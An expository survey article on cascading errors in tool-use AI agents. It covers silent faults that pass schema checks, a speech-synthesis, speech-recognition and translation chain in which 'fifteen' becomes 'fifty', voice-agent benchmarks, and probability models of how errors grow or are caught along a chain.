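# Cascading errors in tool-use agents: when a step accepts a plausible but unchecked result from the step before

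## Tool pipelines and the results passed between steps

A tool-use agent is a language model that works on a task by calling external programs and reading their output. These programs, or tools, can be search engines, databases, calculators, booking services or other AI models, such as speech-to-text models. Many tasks take several calls, and often one call needs another's output. For example, an agent booking a hotel near a conference must first look up where the conference is. A dependent pipeline is a chain or graph of tool calls in which at least one call takes another's output as its input. An intermediate result is anything that one step returns and a later step uses.

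Dependent pipelines are prone to failures in which an early step returns a wrong result that looks normal. The later steps process it as designed, and the user receives a wrong answer even though no step reported a problem. The usual mechanisms for passing results between steps do little to prevent this because they check only the format of a result.

### Tools, schemas and calls

A language model works from a description written by the tool's provider, without access to the tool's code. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out a widely used standard in which the description contains a name, a short account of what the tool does, and a schema, which is a machine-readable description of the tool's inputs and outputs, mainly their names and types. Below is a simplified version of one of the standard's example tools.

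```
get_weather_data
  input    location      string    city or zip code
  output   temperature   number    in Celsius
           conditions    string    the weather in words
           humidity      number    as a percentage
```

To use the tool, the model writes a call with the tool's name and a value for each input, such as "New York" for the location. A server runs the tool and returns a result, such as temperature 22.5, conditions "partly cloudy", and humidity 65. The part of the schema that describes the output is optional. If a provider supplies it, servers must return results that conform to it, and the client (the program between the model and the server) should check that they do.

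That check covers names and types but not the right-hand column, which is prose for a reader. Another weather tool in the same specification reports New York at 72°F. If a server put that 72 into the temperature field above, the result would pass because 72 is a number. A later tool built for Celsius would then compute with 72°C, which is hotter than any air temperature ever recorded on Earth.

Once a result has arrived, it joins the agent's record of the task. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, a benchmark for agents in e-commerce, describe this as a loop. The agent looks at the user's request, the available tools and the history so far, and chooses an action $a$. The environment carries the action out and returns an observation $o$. The pair then goes onto the end of the history:

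$$\text{new history} = \text{old history} + (a, o)$$

Here the plus sign means "append". The update adds $o$ to the history whether or not $o$ is true, so the agent chooses every later action from a history that includes any wrong observations.

### From a plan to a graph

When a request needs several tools, the agent can plan the calls before making any of them. The plan is a graph in which each node is a tool call and each directed edge carries the output of one call to the input of another. The edges never form a loop, so the plan is a directed acyclic graph (DAG).

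*TaskBench* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early and influential set of such graphs to test how well the language models of the day could plan. It linked one tool to another wherever the first tool's output type matched the second's input type. Its Hugging Face domain, based on that company's catalogue of AI tasks, has 23 tools and 225 links, more than two in five of all possible ordered pairs. There are so many links because the data types are coarse, little more than text, image, audio and video. Summaries, captions, transcripts and translations all count as text, so they can all feed the same tools.

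Text-to-speech, speech recognition and translation are among the 23. Text-to-speech takes text and returns audio, speech recognition takes audio and returns text, and translation takes text, so the types permit this plan:

```
node 0   Text-to-Speech                 input: the user's text
node 1   Automatic Speech Recognition   input: output of node 0
node 2   Translation                    input: output of node 1
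```

Shen and colleagues sampled pieces of one to ten tools from the full graph: single nodes, chains, and DAGs in which a tool may draw on several earlier ones or feed several later ones. GPT-4 wrote a user request to suit each piece and filled in the parameters, then automatic checks and human reviewers removed bad samples. A model under test had to reconstruct the graph from the request. Its score depended on how closely its nodes, edges and parameters matched the reference, so a plan could earn full marks without any tool being run. An edge in the graph records that two tools are compatible in type, but the tools must be run to find out whether the audio is intelligible or the transcript correct.

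Some edges pass no result from one step to the next. In another TaskBench domain, which covers 40 everyday services such as booking a flight or paying a bill, an edge means only that one service comes after another in time. Any service can follow any other, which gives 1,560 edges.

In business software, types are even less useful than in TaskBench for matching one tool's output to the next tool's input. *OrchDAG* (Lu, Liu and Dong, 2025) describes tools that return many fields, where the field the next tool needs often has a different name in the output. Its plans therefore have to specify the exact field. For example, `$2.outputkey1` in a call refers to the value of "outputkey1" in the result of task 2. If the planner picks a neighbouring field of the same type, the call still runs, but with the wrong value.

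The language model often carries a value from one call to the next by copying it. In a shopping example from the Model Context Protocol, one tool creates a basket and returns its identifier, and the model has to repeat that identifier in each later call. *ControlLLM* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2023) instead uses an execution engine that stores every intermediate result with its value and type. In a third arrangement, the model writes a short program that calls several tools in succession. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* explains that intermediate results then stay where the program runs, and the agent sees only what the program logs or returns. This keeps private data away from the model, but it also prevents the agent from noticing an odd intermediate value unless the program tests for one or prints it.

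### Explicit faults, silent faults and cascading errors

An explicit fault is a tool failure that produces a visible signal, such as a timeout or an error message. The Model Context Protocol has two ways to report such failures. A protocol error indicates a problem with the request itself, such as naming a tool that does not exist. An execution error comes back as an ordinary result with an error flag and an explanation, such as that a departure date must be in the future. Either error gives the agent evidence of the failure, though the agent may still respond badly.

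A silent fault is a result in the expected format whose content is wrong and which carries no error signal. Zhang and colleagues require that the result differ from the correct one in a way that matters to the task, while remaining plausible and valid under the schema. Their example concerns a user whose viewing history is mostly local football, including one video that refers to fan tokens built on a blockchain. While the team is still developing the agent, a profile tool returns "local sports" as this user's interest. An update then gives the word "blockchain" too much weight, and the tool returns "blockchain" instead. Both labels are valid, so no call fails, and an agent that chooses products for this user will search for the wrong ones.

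The literature has no settled term for these errors, and definitions differ slightly. Zhang and colleagues call them silent errors, *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) calls them quiet, and other researchers call them implicit faults. Kraishan classifies errors by whether an error message reaches the agent. Zhang and colleagues also class malformed and impossible values as explicit, so they would count a reading of −400 °C, which is below absolute zero, as an explicit fault even if it arrived without a warning. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) uses a broader silent category that includes accurate but incomplete results, provided that nobody tells the agent or the user what is missing.

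A cascading error is an error in one step that makes later steps fail or go wrong even though they work as designed. An explicit fault can start one if the agent continues anyway, and so can a mistake by the agent, such as copying the wrong identifier into a call. Silent faults lead to cascading errors most directly because nothing interrupts the run.

An error can also become more serious as it passes between steps, which Singh and colleagues call silent amplification. In one case they describe, an interface returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and the agent reports on "the records", as if it had seen them all. A limit on the size of a reply is harmless enough if everyone knows about it, but here it leads to a false claim of completeness.

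### Three kinds of bad intermediate result

An intermediate result can be bad because its content is wrong, because its content is right but in a form the next tool mishandles, or because it answers a different request. The difference matters mainly for deciding how to fix the error.

The simplest error is wrong content, such as a transcript containing a word the speaker never said or a cache returning last week's price. Zhang and colleagues sort plausible wrong values into seven types. Four concern attributes or values: an attribute swapped for another valid one, a number moved into a neighbouring range, a phrase that sounds equivalent but means something else to the business, and a value that has gone out of date. The other three refer to the wrong object or category: a sibling of the right category, a broader or narrower category, and a similar but different entity. Each type fits the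 schema and looks reasonable, so detecting it requires evidence from outside the result, such as a second source or an outcome contract (a rule that the result must satisfy given the call). Sometimes the agent has no such evidence. Zhang and colleagues left outdated values out of their benchmark because an agent cannot recognise them without some record of what was true when.

When one tool passes a result in a form that the next tool misinterprets, both tools may otherwise be working correctly. For example, one tool may report an accurate temperature in Fahrenheit, and the next may treat it as Celsius and do its arithmetic properly. Similarly, a transcript may have every word right but no punctuation, and a translation tool may then divide it into the wrong sentences. A conversion step between the tools can fix the mismatch. A developer can often find this kind of mismatch before running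 anything by comparing the two tools' descriptions, provided that they mention the relevant unit or convention.

Content that answers a different request is harder to classify because every detail may be accurate. The search in ChIP-Atlas, a biological database, returns similar matches where the user may expect exact ones. In a test by Singh and colleagues, it could not distinguish a molecule from a modified version of that molecule. The agent then has accurate data about something it did not request. The truncated list of records also belongs in this category, because it correctly answers a request for the first 1,000.

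A planner can produce the same effect by connecting tools in the wrong order. One of the faulty samples that Shen and colleagues found in their own dataset is a request to find articles on climate change, analyze their sentiment, and translate any that are not in English. The plan sends the output of the sentiment tool to the translator, which would receive the sentiment result instead of the article. In such cases the agent has to change the call or the plan, because repeating the call would only produce another correct result for the wrong request.

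### Accident and attack

Most of the evidence on these faults concerns accidents. Kraishan lists everyday ones, in which a service times out, a provider retires a service, a minor release renames a field, or a cache returns a stale value of the right type. Zhang and colleagues point to changes in business data, tool code or deployed versions between when a team builds an agent and when it runs. Researchers mostly study such accidents through fault injection, which means deliberately corrupting a tool's response in a test to see what the agent does.

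Singh and colleagues, by contrast, looked for silent faults in existing tools. They audited 15 biological databases and similar resources that agents can reach through ToolUniverse, an environment for scientific tools, and confirmed 91 failures. Of these, 52 arose in the resources' own programming interfaces and 25 in the wrappers, the code that adapts those interfaces for agents. Missing data or fields were the most frequent problem. The auditors built their tests around faults they already suspected, so the audit shows that silent faults occur in working tools but not how common they are.

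An attacker who controls a tool, or the data behind it, can exploit a step that doesn't check its input by supplying a plausible false result. Model Context Protocol (2025) requires clients to distrust a server's own notes on how its tools behave unless they trust the server, and advises them to validate tool results before passing them to the language model. How much this validation protects against false results depends on what it tests. A check against the schema alone will accept a false price because it is still a number.

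## From text to speech to transcript to translation: where the chain breaks

The *TaskBench* plan that turns text into speech, transcribes the speech and translates the transcript shows how a wrong result gets past each step. Speech researchers have studied the plan's last two steps for more than thirty years. They use "cascade" for a recogniser followed by a translator, and "error propagation" for the effect of recognition mistakes on the translation.

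### Text-to-speech

Before a text-to-speech tool can produce audio, it has to work out how to read abbreviations and numbers aloud. "Dr." can mean "doctor" or "drive", and "1500" can be a quantity, a year or a time of day. Ruiz and Federico (2019), in *Phonetically-Oriented Word Error Alignment for Speech Recognition Error Analysis in Speech Translation*, describe a conventional engine that uses a pronunciation dictionary, letter-to-sound rules, and context-dependent rules for numbers, ordinals and acronyms. The engine converts the words into phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, and the phonemes into speech. Newer systems learn much of this from recordings, but they must still choose one reading of each number and abbreviation.

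When a text-to-speech engine misreads its input, it produces clear audio of the wrong words. If it expands "Dr. Reyes" as "drive Reyes", even a perfect recogniser will write "drive Reyes". Names are hard for the engine because pronunciation dictionaries omit many of them and their spelling often follows the rules of another language. An engine built for English might pronounce "Reyes" as one syllable, and the recogniser would then probably write "rays".

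Speech loses some information even when the pronunciation is right. It does not carry spelling, so surnames spelled differently can sound identical. It does not distinguish "15" from "fifteen", or a capital letter from a small one, which matters in a web address. Punctuation survives only as pauses and intonation. An agent that works in text cannot listen to the audio.

### Speech recognition

A speech recogniser takes audio and returns text. It scores many possible word sequences by how well they fit the sound and how likely they are as language, and it normally returns only the sequence with the best score. The standard measure of its accuracy is the word error rate (WER):

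$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and $N$ is the number of words in the reference (the correct transcript). WER can exceed 100% because a transcript can contain any number of extra words.

The score partly reflects formatting. If the reference has "Dr." and the transcript has "doctor", that counts as an error unless someone first converts both to the same form. Ruiz and Federico compared eight English recognisers from a 2013 evaluation on 580 utterances from TED talks. Removing such differences lowered each recogniser's WER by about five percentage points, from 14.4% to 9.2% for the most accurate one.

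WER also obscures how errors arise. In one transcript "anatomy" became "and that to me", which WER counts as one substitution and three insertions, although the recogniser mistook only one word. When Ruiz and Federico realigned the transcripts by sound, about 30% of all errors were sound-alike stretches such as "soy clones" for "cyclones". Most of these stretches replaced a single content word, and a translation depends more on content words than on words like "the" or "of".

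Speech recognisers sometimes write words that nobody said. They favour likely wording, which helps them choose between similar sounds but can also override the audio. Ruiz and Federico suspect this is why a recogniser wrote "today" for "a day" and "crudely" for "crude leaf". Recent recognisers that generate text as a language model does can invent whole sentences, especially over silence or noise, and these read as fluently as the rest of the transcript.

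A wrong language setting usually does more visible damage. Many recognisers take the spoken language as an input, and a schema can check only that the value is a supported language. Given English speech and a Spanish setting, a recogniser may return Spanish words that resemble the English sounds, or a loose Spanish translation. No single setting suits a speaker who changes language mid-sentence. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025), a large comparison of speech translation systems, includes this kind of switching among its nine difficult conditions.

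*FOCAL* (Choudhary and Purwar, 2026) comes closest to measuring speech synthesis and speech recognition together, in a small demonstration. Choudhary and Purwar had a language model play a customer and talk to a shopping agent through synthetic speech, then compared the text each side wrote with a transcript of its spoken form. Over twelve conversations, the word error rate ranged from 3.9% to 18.8%. In one reply, the agent wrote the postcode 66764 and a map link, but the transcript had 66064 and ended the link with "I've already upymoingga". In another, a street called Gleichner Oval became "Glide Mare Oval". The comparison cannot show whether the synthetic voice mispronounced these items or the recogniser transcribed them wrongly.

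The postcode error also distorted the grading. Choudhary and Purwar used GPT-4.1 to score the conversations from the original text and the transcripts. GPT-4.1 gave the agent's tool use a zero and described the postcode as apparently made up, although the agent's own text had the right number. A developer who relied on that score would have looked for the fault in the wrong component.

### Translation

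The last tool translates the transcript. A modern translation model produces words that are likely given the source and the translation so far, so its output tends to be grammatical even when the source is wrong. If the speaker said "fifteen" but the transcript has "fifty milligram", nothing in those words indicates the error.

*Speech Translation and the End-to-End Promise* (Sperber and Paulik, 2020), a survey of the field's history, traces cascades back to the late 1980s. Many early cascades used a translator that first parsed each sentence into a representation of its meaning. The parsers could not handle malformed input, so recognition errors were especially harmful. Statistical translators, which learn from example translations, coped somewhat better. This tolerance makes errors harder for an agent to catch, because a later step can detect a failed parse, but a fluent translation of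 a wrong transcript shows no sign of the error.

The translator also works without the speaker's intonation. Sperber and Paulik give the example "this is my niece, Lucy". Depending on how the speaker says it, Lucy is either the niece or the person meeting her, and the two meanings need different sentences in Japanese. Even when every word of the transcript is correct, the translator may have to guess which meaning the speaker intended.

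### One wrong word and a wrong language

In this illustrative example, a user gives an agent a sentence to pass on in Spanish, and the agent sends it through all three tools.

```
user's text   Dr. Reyes moved the 15 mg dose to 6 pm
spoken        doctor Reyes moved the fifteen milligram dose to six p m
transcript    doctor Reyes moved the fifty milligram dose to six p m
translation   El Dr. Reyes pasó la dosis de 50 mg a las 18:00
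```

The recogniser has replaced one of 11 spoken words, so the WER is 1/11, or 9.1% (10% if the scorer treats "pm" as one word). The 9.1% figure is about the average for the most accurate recogniser in Ruiz and Federico's comparison, yet the instruction now gives more than three times the intended dose. If the recogniser had dropped "the" instead, the WER would have been the same and the translation would probably have been right.

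Suppose instead that the agent set the recogniser to the wrong language. Nearly every word of the transcript might then be wrong, giving a WER of around 100% or more, at least ten times that of the "fifty" error. But this failure is much easier to catch, because anyone who read the transcript or the translation would see that it had nothing to do with a doctor or a dose. The "fifty" error leaves a sensible sentence with a plausible number, so a reader without the original has no reason to question it. The translator will return something in both cases, so even the obvious failure reaches the user if neither the agent nor a person reads the output first.

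A better recogniser is not the best remedy here, because the agent had the correct text from the start. It could have translated that text directly:

```
node 0   Translation      input: the user's text
node 1   Text-to-Speech   input: output of node 0, if the user wants audio
```

Neither speech tool can now affect the written translation. A planner may still choose the longer route because a graph built from data types allows it, or because the user mentions both audio and translation in one request. If the user also wants to hear the original, a second text-to-speech call can take the original text as input, and the translation need not depend on that call.

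Speech recognition is necessary when the content exists only as speech, as in a phone call or a recorded meeting. Developers also have reason to send known text through a speech synthesiser and a recogniser to test them, as Choudhary and Purwar did. Otherwise, a step should take its input from the earliest version that contains what it needs.

### How recognition errors affect a translation

Ruiz, Di Gangi and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Tolerance of Neural Machine Translation Systems Against Speech Recognition Errors*, measured how recognition errors affect translation when the translator has only the transcript. They translated transcripts of 1,124 utterances from TED talks, again produced by eight recognisers, from English into French. They used a neural network and an older phrase-based system, which translates short stretches of text and joins them together.

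BLEU measures a translation's overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The neural system scored 47.9 on correct transcripts and between 38.1 and 42.5 on the recognisers' output, whose word error rate (WER) ranged from 16.6% down to 9.2%. On average, each extra percentage point of WER went with about 0.6 points more translation error, measured by the edits needed to turn the output into the human translation. Substitutions harmed the neural system most, followed by insertions and then deletions.

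Some of the damage appeared far from the original mistake. In one case, a recogniser wrote "step back" for "stepped back" but transcribed the rest of the sentence correctly. The speaker went on to describe being at the "cold, hard center" of a storm. With the correct transcript, the neural system translated this part properly, but with "step" it produced the French for "in the cold and the centre", dropping "hard". The phrase-based system also mistranslated the beginning of the sentence, but its translation of the rest did not change. In another case, the recogniser transcribed "And he" as "An" in "And he emailed me this picture", and the neural system returned *une photo m'a envoyé cette photo*, "a photo sent me this photo".

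The neural system was still better overall, by about three BLEU points on the recognisers' output. Ruiz and colleagues tested a 2016 model trained on clean transcripts, and a current language model would probably repair "An emailed me" from context. But context would not reveal an error in "fifty milligram", which is good English and a possible dose.

### Passing on several transcripts

A recogniser usually has other candidates when it returns its best guess, and one way to limit error propagation is to keep them. Sperber and Paulik set out the reasoning in a formula. Let $X$ be the audio, $S$ a possible transcript and $T$ a possible translation. The best translation is

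$$\hat{T} = \arg\max_T \sum_S P(T \mid S, X)\, P(S \mid X)$$

For each translation, this formula multiplies the probability of each possible transcript by the probability of the translation given that transcript and the audio, then adds up the products. An ordinary cascade simplifies the formula in two ways. It removes the audio $X$ from the translation probability, so the translator cannot use intonation or anything else that the transcript omits. It also replaces the sum with the single most probable transcript $S$ and discards the others.

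Training the two models separately causes other mismatches besides missing punctuation. A recogniser is trained on speech and may transcribe every hesitation, but a translator is trained mainly on edited writing, so developers often remove hesitations from the transcript before translation.

The full sum has too many terms to compute. Researchers in the 1990s approximated it with the top few transcripts, and later with lattices, graphs that compactly store many alternative word sequences. According to Sperber and Paulik, lattices helped most when the audio was difficult.

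In *When End-to-End is Overkill*, Min, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined how much the discarded candidate transcripts contain, using GigaST, about 7.5 million English utterances paired with Chinese translations. The recogniser's first transcript contained 92.0% of the distinct words in the reference. The first five together contained 94.3%, and the first twenty 95.5%. When they translated each of the top five separately, the first transcript gave the best translation only 45% of the time. In one example, the first transcript had "distributed lecture", and "ledger" appeared in a lower-ranked one.

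Min and colleagues then built a translator that takes five aligned transcripts as input, together with features from the audio. After one round of training it reached a BLEU score of 37.3, against 36.8 for the ordinary cascade and 40.2 for translation from the correct text. This was a modest gain, and most of the loss from recognition errors remained. The fully trained version was comparable to the better of two direct speech translation models, which scored 38.0. Without the alignment step, the extra transcripts raised the score by only 0.1.

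Extra candidates help when the surrounding words favour one of them. "Distributed ledger" is a common phrase and "distributed lecture" is not, so a translator given both can choose well. The dose example is harder. If the recogniser gives "fifty" a probability of 55% and "fifteen" 45%, and each number has its own translation, the sum gives about 0.55 to "50 mg" and 0.45 to "15 mg", so the wrong dose still ranks first. An agent could still use the list, because two close candidates for a dose are a good reason to ask the user. It can't do this if the tool returns only its top transcript.

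### Spoken questions in Telugu

Translation scores do not show whether a recognition error changes what a user receives. *VākQA* (Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 2,001 spoken quiz questions in Telugu, a language of southern India. The questions came from YouTube videos, and human annotators checked the transcripts and translated them into English. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered each question from several versions of the input. Gemini also graded the answers from 1 to 5, where 5 means completely correct.

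| What Gemini received | Mean score | Change from correct Telugu text |
|---|---|---|
| Correct Telugu text | 3.63 | |
| Human translation into English | 3.52 | −0.11 |
| Telugu transcript from one of two recognisers | 3.40 or 3.09 | −0.23 or −0.54 |
| The Telugu audio itself | 3.28 | −0.35 |
| Machine translation of the correct text, by one of two systems | 3.05 or 2.74 | −0.58 or −0.89 |
| Machine translation of a transcript | 2.44 to 2.80 | −0.83 to −1.19 |

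The more accurate recogniser had a WER of 30%, or about two wrong words in a typical seven-word question. Even so, 83% of the answers scored the same as they did with the correct text, while 12% scored worse and 5% scored better, so many of the word errors must have been harmless. Others changed the question's meaning. In a question about what causes ringworm, the recogniser replaced the word for ringworm with an unrelated word that sounds similar, and Gemini answered "heat" instead of "fungus".

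Machine translation caused a larger loss than speech recognition did. Some of that loss comes from meaning that disappears in translation. A Telugu question about "our" country's first satellite clearly refers to India, but Gemini answered "Sputnik" when given the English version.

In these averages, the errors of the two steps add up rather than multiply, although Akkiraju and colleagues describe them as compounding. With the more accurate recogniser, the loss was 0.23 from recognition alone and 0.58 from the better translator alone. These sum to 0.81, and the measured loss for the two in sequence was 0.83. With the same recogniser and the other translator, the sum and the measured loss were both 1.12. With the less accurate recogniser, the combined loss was smaller than the sum of the separate losses.

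The full pipeline can also improve results despite its errors. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 1.41 on correct Telugu text and between 1.76 and 1.96 on the pipeline's error-prone English. It handles English so much better than Telugu that the benefit of translation outweighed the errors. Gemini handles Telugu well and, on average, gained nothing from translation.

Small differences in these scores may be unreliable. Gemini graded its own answers, although its grades agreed well with human raters' grades on a sample of 400 answers and were slightly stricter. The more accurate recogniser also helped extract the questions from the videos, so questions it could not transcribe may be missing from the benchmark. That would make the recogniser look better than it is.

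### Cascaded and direct translation

A direct system translates speech without first committing to a transcript, so it avoids the step where "fifteen" can become "fifty", and it can also use intonation. Comparisons with cascades have favored each approach at different times, largely because of training data. A cascade can learn from separate, plentiful collections of transcribed speech and translated text, but a direct system needs speech paired with translations. Sperber, Neubig and colleagues (2019) found in *Attention-Passing Models for Robust and Data-Efficient End-to-End Speech Translation* that direct models needed more data than cascades to perform well and made poor use of transcribed speech and translated text. At the time, the largest collections of speech paired with translations held about 200 hours, against about 2,000 for speech recognition.

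Sperber and colleagues proposed a design between the cascade and the direct model. Their model still produces a transcript internally, but at each point it passes the translation stage a numerical summary of the relevant audio instead of the words. A wrong word does less harm because the summary depends much more on where in the recording the model was attending than on which word it chose. The design outperformed both alternatives in their tests.

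Papi and colleagues ran the most systematic recent comparison, testing 22 systems on 16 benchmarks and 13 language pairs. Twelve were cascades, four were older direct translation models, and six were speech language models, which are large language models that accept audio. The cascades were the most reliable overall, and the older direct models trailed. Two speech language models, Voxtral and Qwen3-Omni, matched the best cascades and sometimes beat them. On FLEURS, a set of clean recordings, the best cascades scored 93.6 out of 100 when translating from English, and Voxtral scored 94.7. Papi and colleagues note that people agree with the metric about 90% of the time when two systems differ by two points, so Voxtral's 1.1-point lead is too small to mean much. They tested only models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may compare differently.

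Results from IWSLT, an annual conference that runs speech translation contests, also favoured cascades until recently. *End-to-end Automatic Speech Recognition and Speech Translation* (2025) reports that every entry in one main track of the 2024 contest was a cascade, and its own direct models did not match a cascade at translating English to German. *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) again uses a cascade, because cascades had performed best the year before and because the team could pick each component freely.

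The evidence for direct systems has grown as well. *Revisiting Direct Speech-to-Text Translation with Speech LLMs* (2025) compares how a single model translates speech with and without an intermediate transcript. Direct translation improved more steadily as the training data increased. Much of that data was made by machine-translating transcripts, which suggests that the shortage of real speech translations may matter less than it once did. *Ti-Audio* (2026) reports that a direct model beat cascades for Tibetan.

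*Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026) attributes a gap in translation quality between Qwen3-Omni and two cascades to error propagation. For translation into English, Qwen3-Omni scored 0.880 on a learned quality metric, and the cascades scored 0.861 and 0.852. For spoken translations from English into other languages, automatic naturalness ratings were 4.32 for Qwen3-Omni and at most 2.66 for the cascades. The comparison cannot establish that error propagation caused the gap in translation quality, because the systems use different models throughout, and Qwen3-Omni may simply translate better.

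A system that answers directly from audio can misinterpret sounds too. In *VākQA*, Gemini was given the audio and answered that the state fruit of Telangana was Bathukamma, which is a festival. The Telugu words for "fruit" and "festival" sound alike. Direct audio scored better than transcripts from one recogniser and worse than transcripts from the other, so in that test the quality of the recogniser mattered more than the choice between audio and transcripts.

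After such a mistake, a cascade leaves a transcript that the agent can inspect, search for numbers and names, or compare with the original text if it has it. A developer can also trace a fault to one component and replace it. For instance, Papi and colleagues found that a cascade's gender bias depended mainly on the language model that did the translating, and that swapping this model reduced the bias considerably. A direct system may leave nothing to examine between the audio and the answer, although researchers are training models to judge a translation straight from the audio, as in *HydraQE* (2026). For an agent that has to act on doses, names or account numbers, the transcript is a good reason to prefer a cascade when the two designs are otherwise close.

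### Voice agents

A misrecognised word has further consequences when an agent uses it to call a tool. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 278 customer service tasks in retail, air travel and telecommunications. A simulated customer with a synthetic voice phoned an agent, which had to make the right changes in a database. The agents were voice models that Google, OpenAI and xAI released between December 2025 and February 2026. These models process audio without a separate transcription step.

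GPT-5, working in text, completed 85% of the tasks. The voice agents completed between 31% and 51% with clear American speech and no background noise. With noise, varied accents and interruptions, they completed between 26% and 38%. In the retail tasks, accents alone lowered xAI's success rate by 18 percentage points and Google's by one. The accents were synthetic, so these figures are only a rough guide to how the agents would perform with real callers.

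Speech explains only part of the gap. GPT-5 can reason at length before it replies, which an agent in a live conversation cannot. GPT-4.1, a text model that does not reason in this way, completed 54% of tasks, only slightly more than the best voice agent in clear conditions. Ray and colleagues also examined 91 failed conversations, chosen from tasks that text models could do or that most voice agents managed in clear conditions. The first serious error was a transcription error by the agent in 26 conversations and a logical error by the agent in 29. The study included no cascaded agents, so it does not show whether a separate recogniser would have done better.

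The most common obstacle was authentication, where the agent confirms who is calling. The agents got names and email addresses wrong even when customers spelled them out letter by letter, which the agents were instructed to ask for. The lookup then failed, and the agent could not go on to the return, refund or change of address the customer wanted. The failed lookup at least stopped the agent from continuing with the wrong name. If a misheard name belonged to another customer, though, a lookup by name alone would succeed, and every later tool call would act on the wrong account.

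## How errors grow or fade along a chain

A misheard name can send every later tool call to the wrong customer account, while many other wrong words in a transcript do no harm. The damage depends on what the later steps do with the error. The simplest model of a chain leaves this out, because its only inputs are the accuracy of each step and the number of steps.

### The product rule

Suppose that each of $n$ steps gives a right result with probability $p$ and that nothing repairs a wrong one. The chain then succeeds with probability

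$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

If each step succeeds with probability $p = 0.95$, three steps all succeed with probability 0.857 and ten with probability 0.599. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that even if $p$ is 0.99, the probability of success falls below one half at 69 steps.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists three assumptions behind this rule: errors at different steps are independent, every step has the same error probability, and the final answer is right only if every step is right. If the probabilities differ, one can simply multiply the separate values. The other two assumptions rarely hold in a dependent pipeline. Models from the same family often share biases, so their errors tend to occur together. A later step may also compensate for an earlier error.

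Researchers sometimes use the rule to explain a poor result after the fact. In *Less Is More* (2026), a study of chatbots that answer questions about program code, a tool-using agent matched the right result in 25.0% of cases, against 58.3% for another approach with the same model. The agent took 4.8 steps on average, and *Less Is More* reports that 90% accuracy per step would give about 59% success. The 90% is assumed, and the paper states that it did not isolate compounding experimentally. Some per-step accuracy $p$ will match any success rate (75% would give the agent's 25%), so such a match is not evidence for the rule.

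### When steps depend on one another

If ten steps each fail in 5% of runs, the chain's success rate can be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It is 95% if all the failures occur in the same runs and 50% if no two occur in the same run. If the failures are independent, it is 59.9%, the product of the ten steps' success rates.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues that positively correlated errors make success fall faster than the product rule predicts, but its formula does not hold in general. If ten steps all fail together in 5% of runs and all succeed in the rest, the true success rate is 95%, but the formula gives at most about 7%. When each step's error rate stays the same, clustering errors in the same runs usually leaves more runs without any errors.

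Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, tested the product rule directly. They built simulated business systems in which 19 models had to complete tasks through programming interfaces, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a reading. The same subtasks appeared alone and in chains of up to 20. They excluded two systems in which no model completed the longest chains. In the other nine, the product of the single-subtask success rates predicted that 41.4% of the 20-subtask runs would succeed, but 74.4% did.

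Part of this gap comes from the grading, which counted only a chain's last subtask and the earlier subtasks that later ones needed, so some mistakes did not affect the grade. Wan and colleagues attribute the rest to correlated ability, since models that handle a system's early subtasks tend to handle its later ones. Two of the nine systems produced about three quarters of the failed 20-subtask runs. In the other seven, about 92% of runs succeeded, close to the 93% for single subtasks. Longer chains failed more often mainly because some of them included a part that most models could not do. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) also found that agents generally did worse as tool chains grew longer, though not every model declined steadily.

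Dependence between steps can also add errors to a run that has already gone wrong. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's accuracy fell after researchers inserted wrong outputs into its history. In another study they cite, when one tool call departed from the standard sequence, the next was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too. Under the product rule, these extra errors don't affect the outcome, because a run with one error has already failed. They matter when the agent can recover, because each one gives it more to correct.

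### Adding detection and repair

Let $q$ be the probability that a step returns a silent fault, $d$ the probability that the agent detects it, and $r$ the probability that the agent repairs a fault it has detected. A step ends well if it has no fault or if the agent both detects and repairs the fault, so

$$P(\text{success}) = (1 - q + q\,d\,r)^n$$

With $q = 0.05$ and $d = r = 0.6$, each step ends correctly with probability 0.968, and a ten-step chain succeeds with probability 0.722 instead of 0.599. These numbers are illustrative, and measured detection rates vary with the type of fault.

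Detection and repair contribute equally to success in this formula, but missing a fault and failing to repair one lead to different failures. If the agent stops and reports a problem whenever it detects a fault it cannot repair, ten steps with $q = 0.05$ end as follows.

| Detection $d$ | Repair $r$ | Right answer | Agent stops and reports a problem | Wrong answer without warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
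| 0 | 0 | 59.9% | 0% | 40.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 72.2% | 11.4% | 16.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 79.2% | 16.6% | 4.2% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 79.2% | 3.0% | 17.8% |

The last two rows have the same success rate, but the agent with better detection gives less than a quarter as many unflagged wrong answers. If a wrong answer does more harm than an unfinished task, a developer should improve detection first.

The formula leaves out false alarms, which waste time and may lead an agent to change a correct result. It also treats each check as independent of the error, although a model that misreads a result may misread it again when checking.

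Such quantities are also hard to estimate from data. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) scored tool calls once with a correct history and once with the agent's own history, intending the difference to indicate error propagation. The study then tried to fit a model of how severe errors are and how often agents recover, but the fit failed because the scoring rule, rather than the data, determined both values.

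### Amplification and attenuation

An error grows, or amplifies, when a later step turns it into a larger one. It fades, or attenuates, when a later step ignores or corrects it. The same step can do either. Suppose a shop automatically refunds orders under $50. If a tool reports a $51 order as $49, the $2 error causes an automatic refund that the rule doesn't allow. If it reports a $30 order as $28, the shop makes the same decision it would have made with the right amount. A step that looks up the order again can correct the amount. Other steps pass an error on unchanged, as the translator did with the misheard 15 mg dose.

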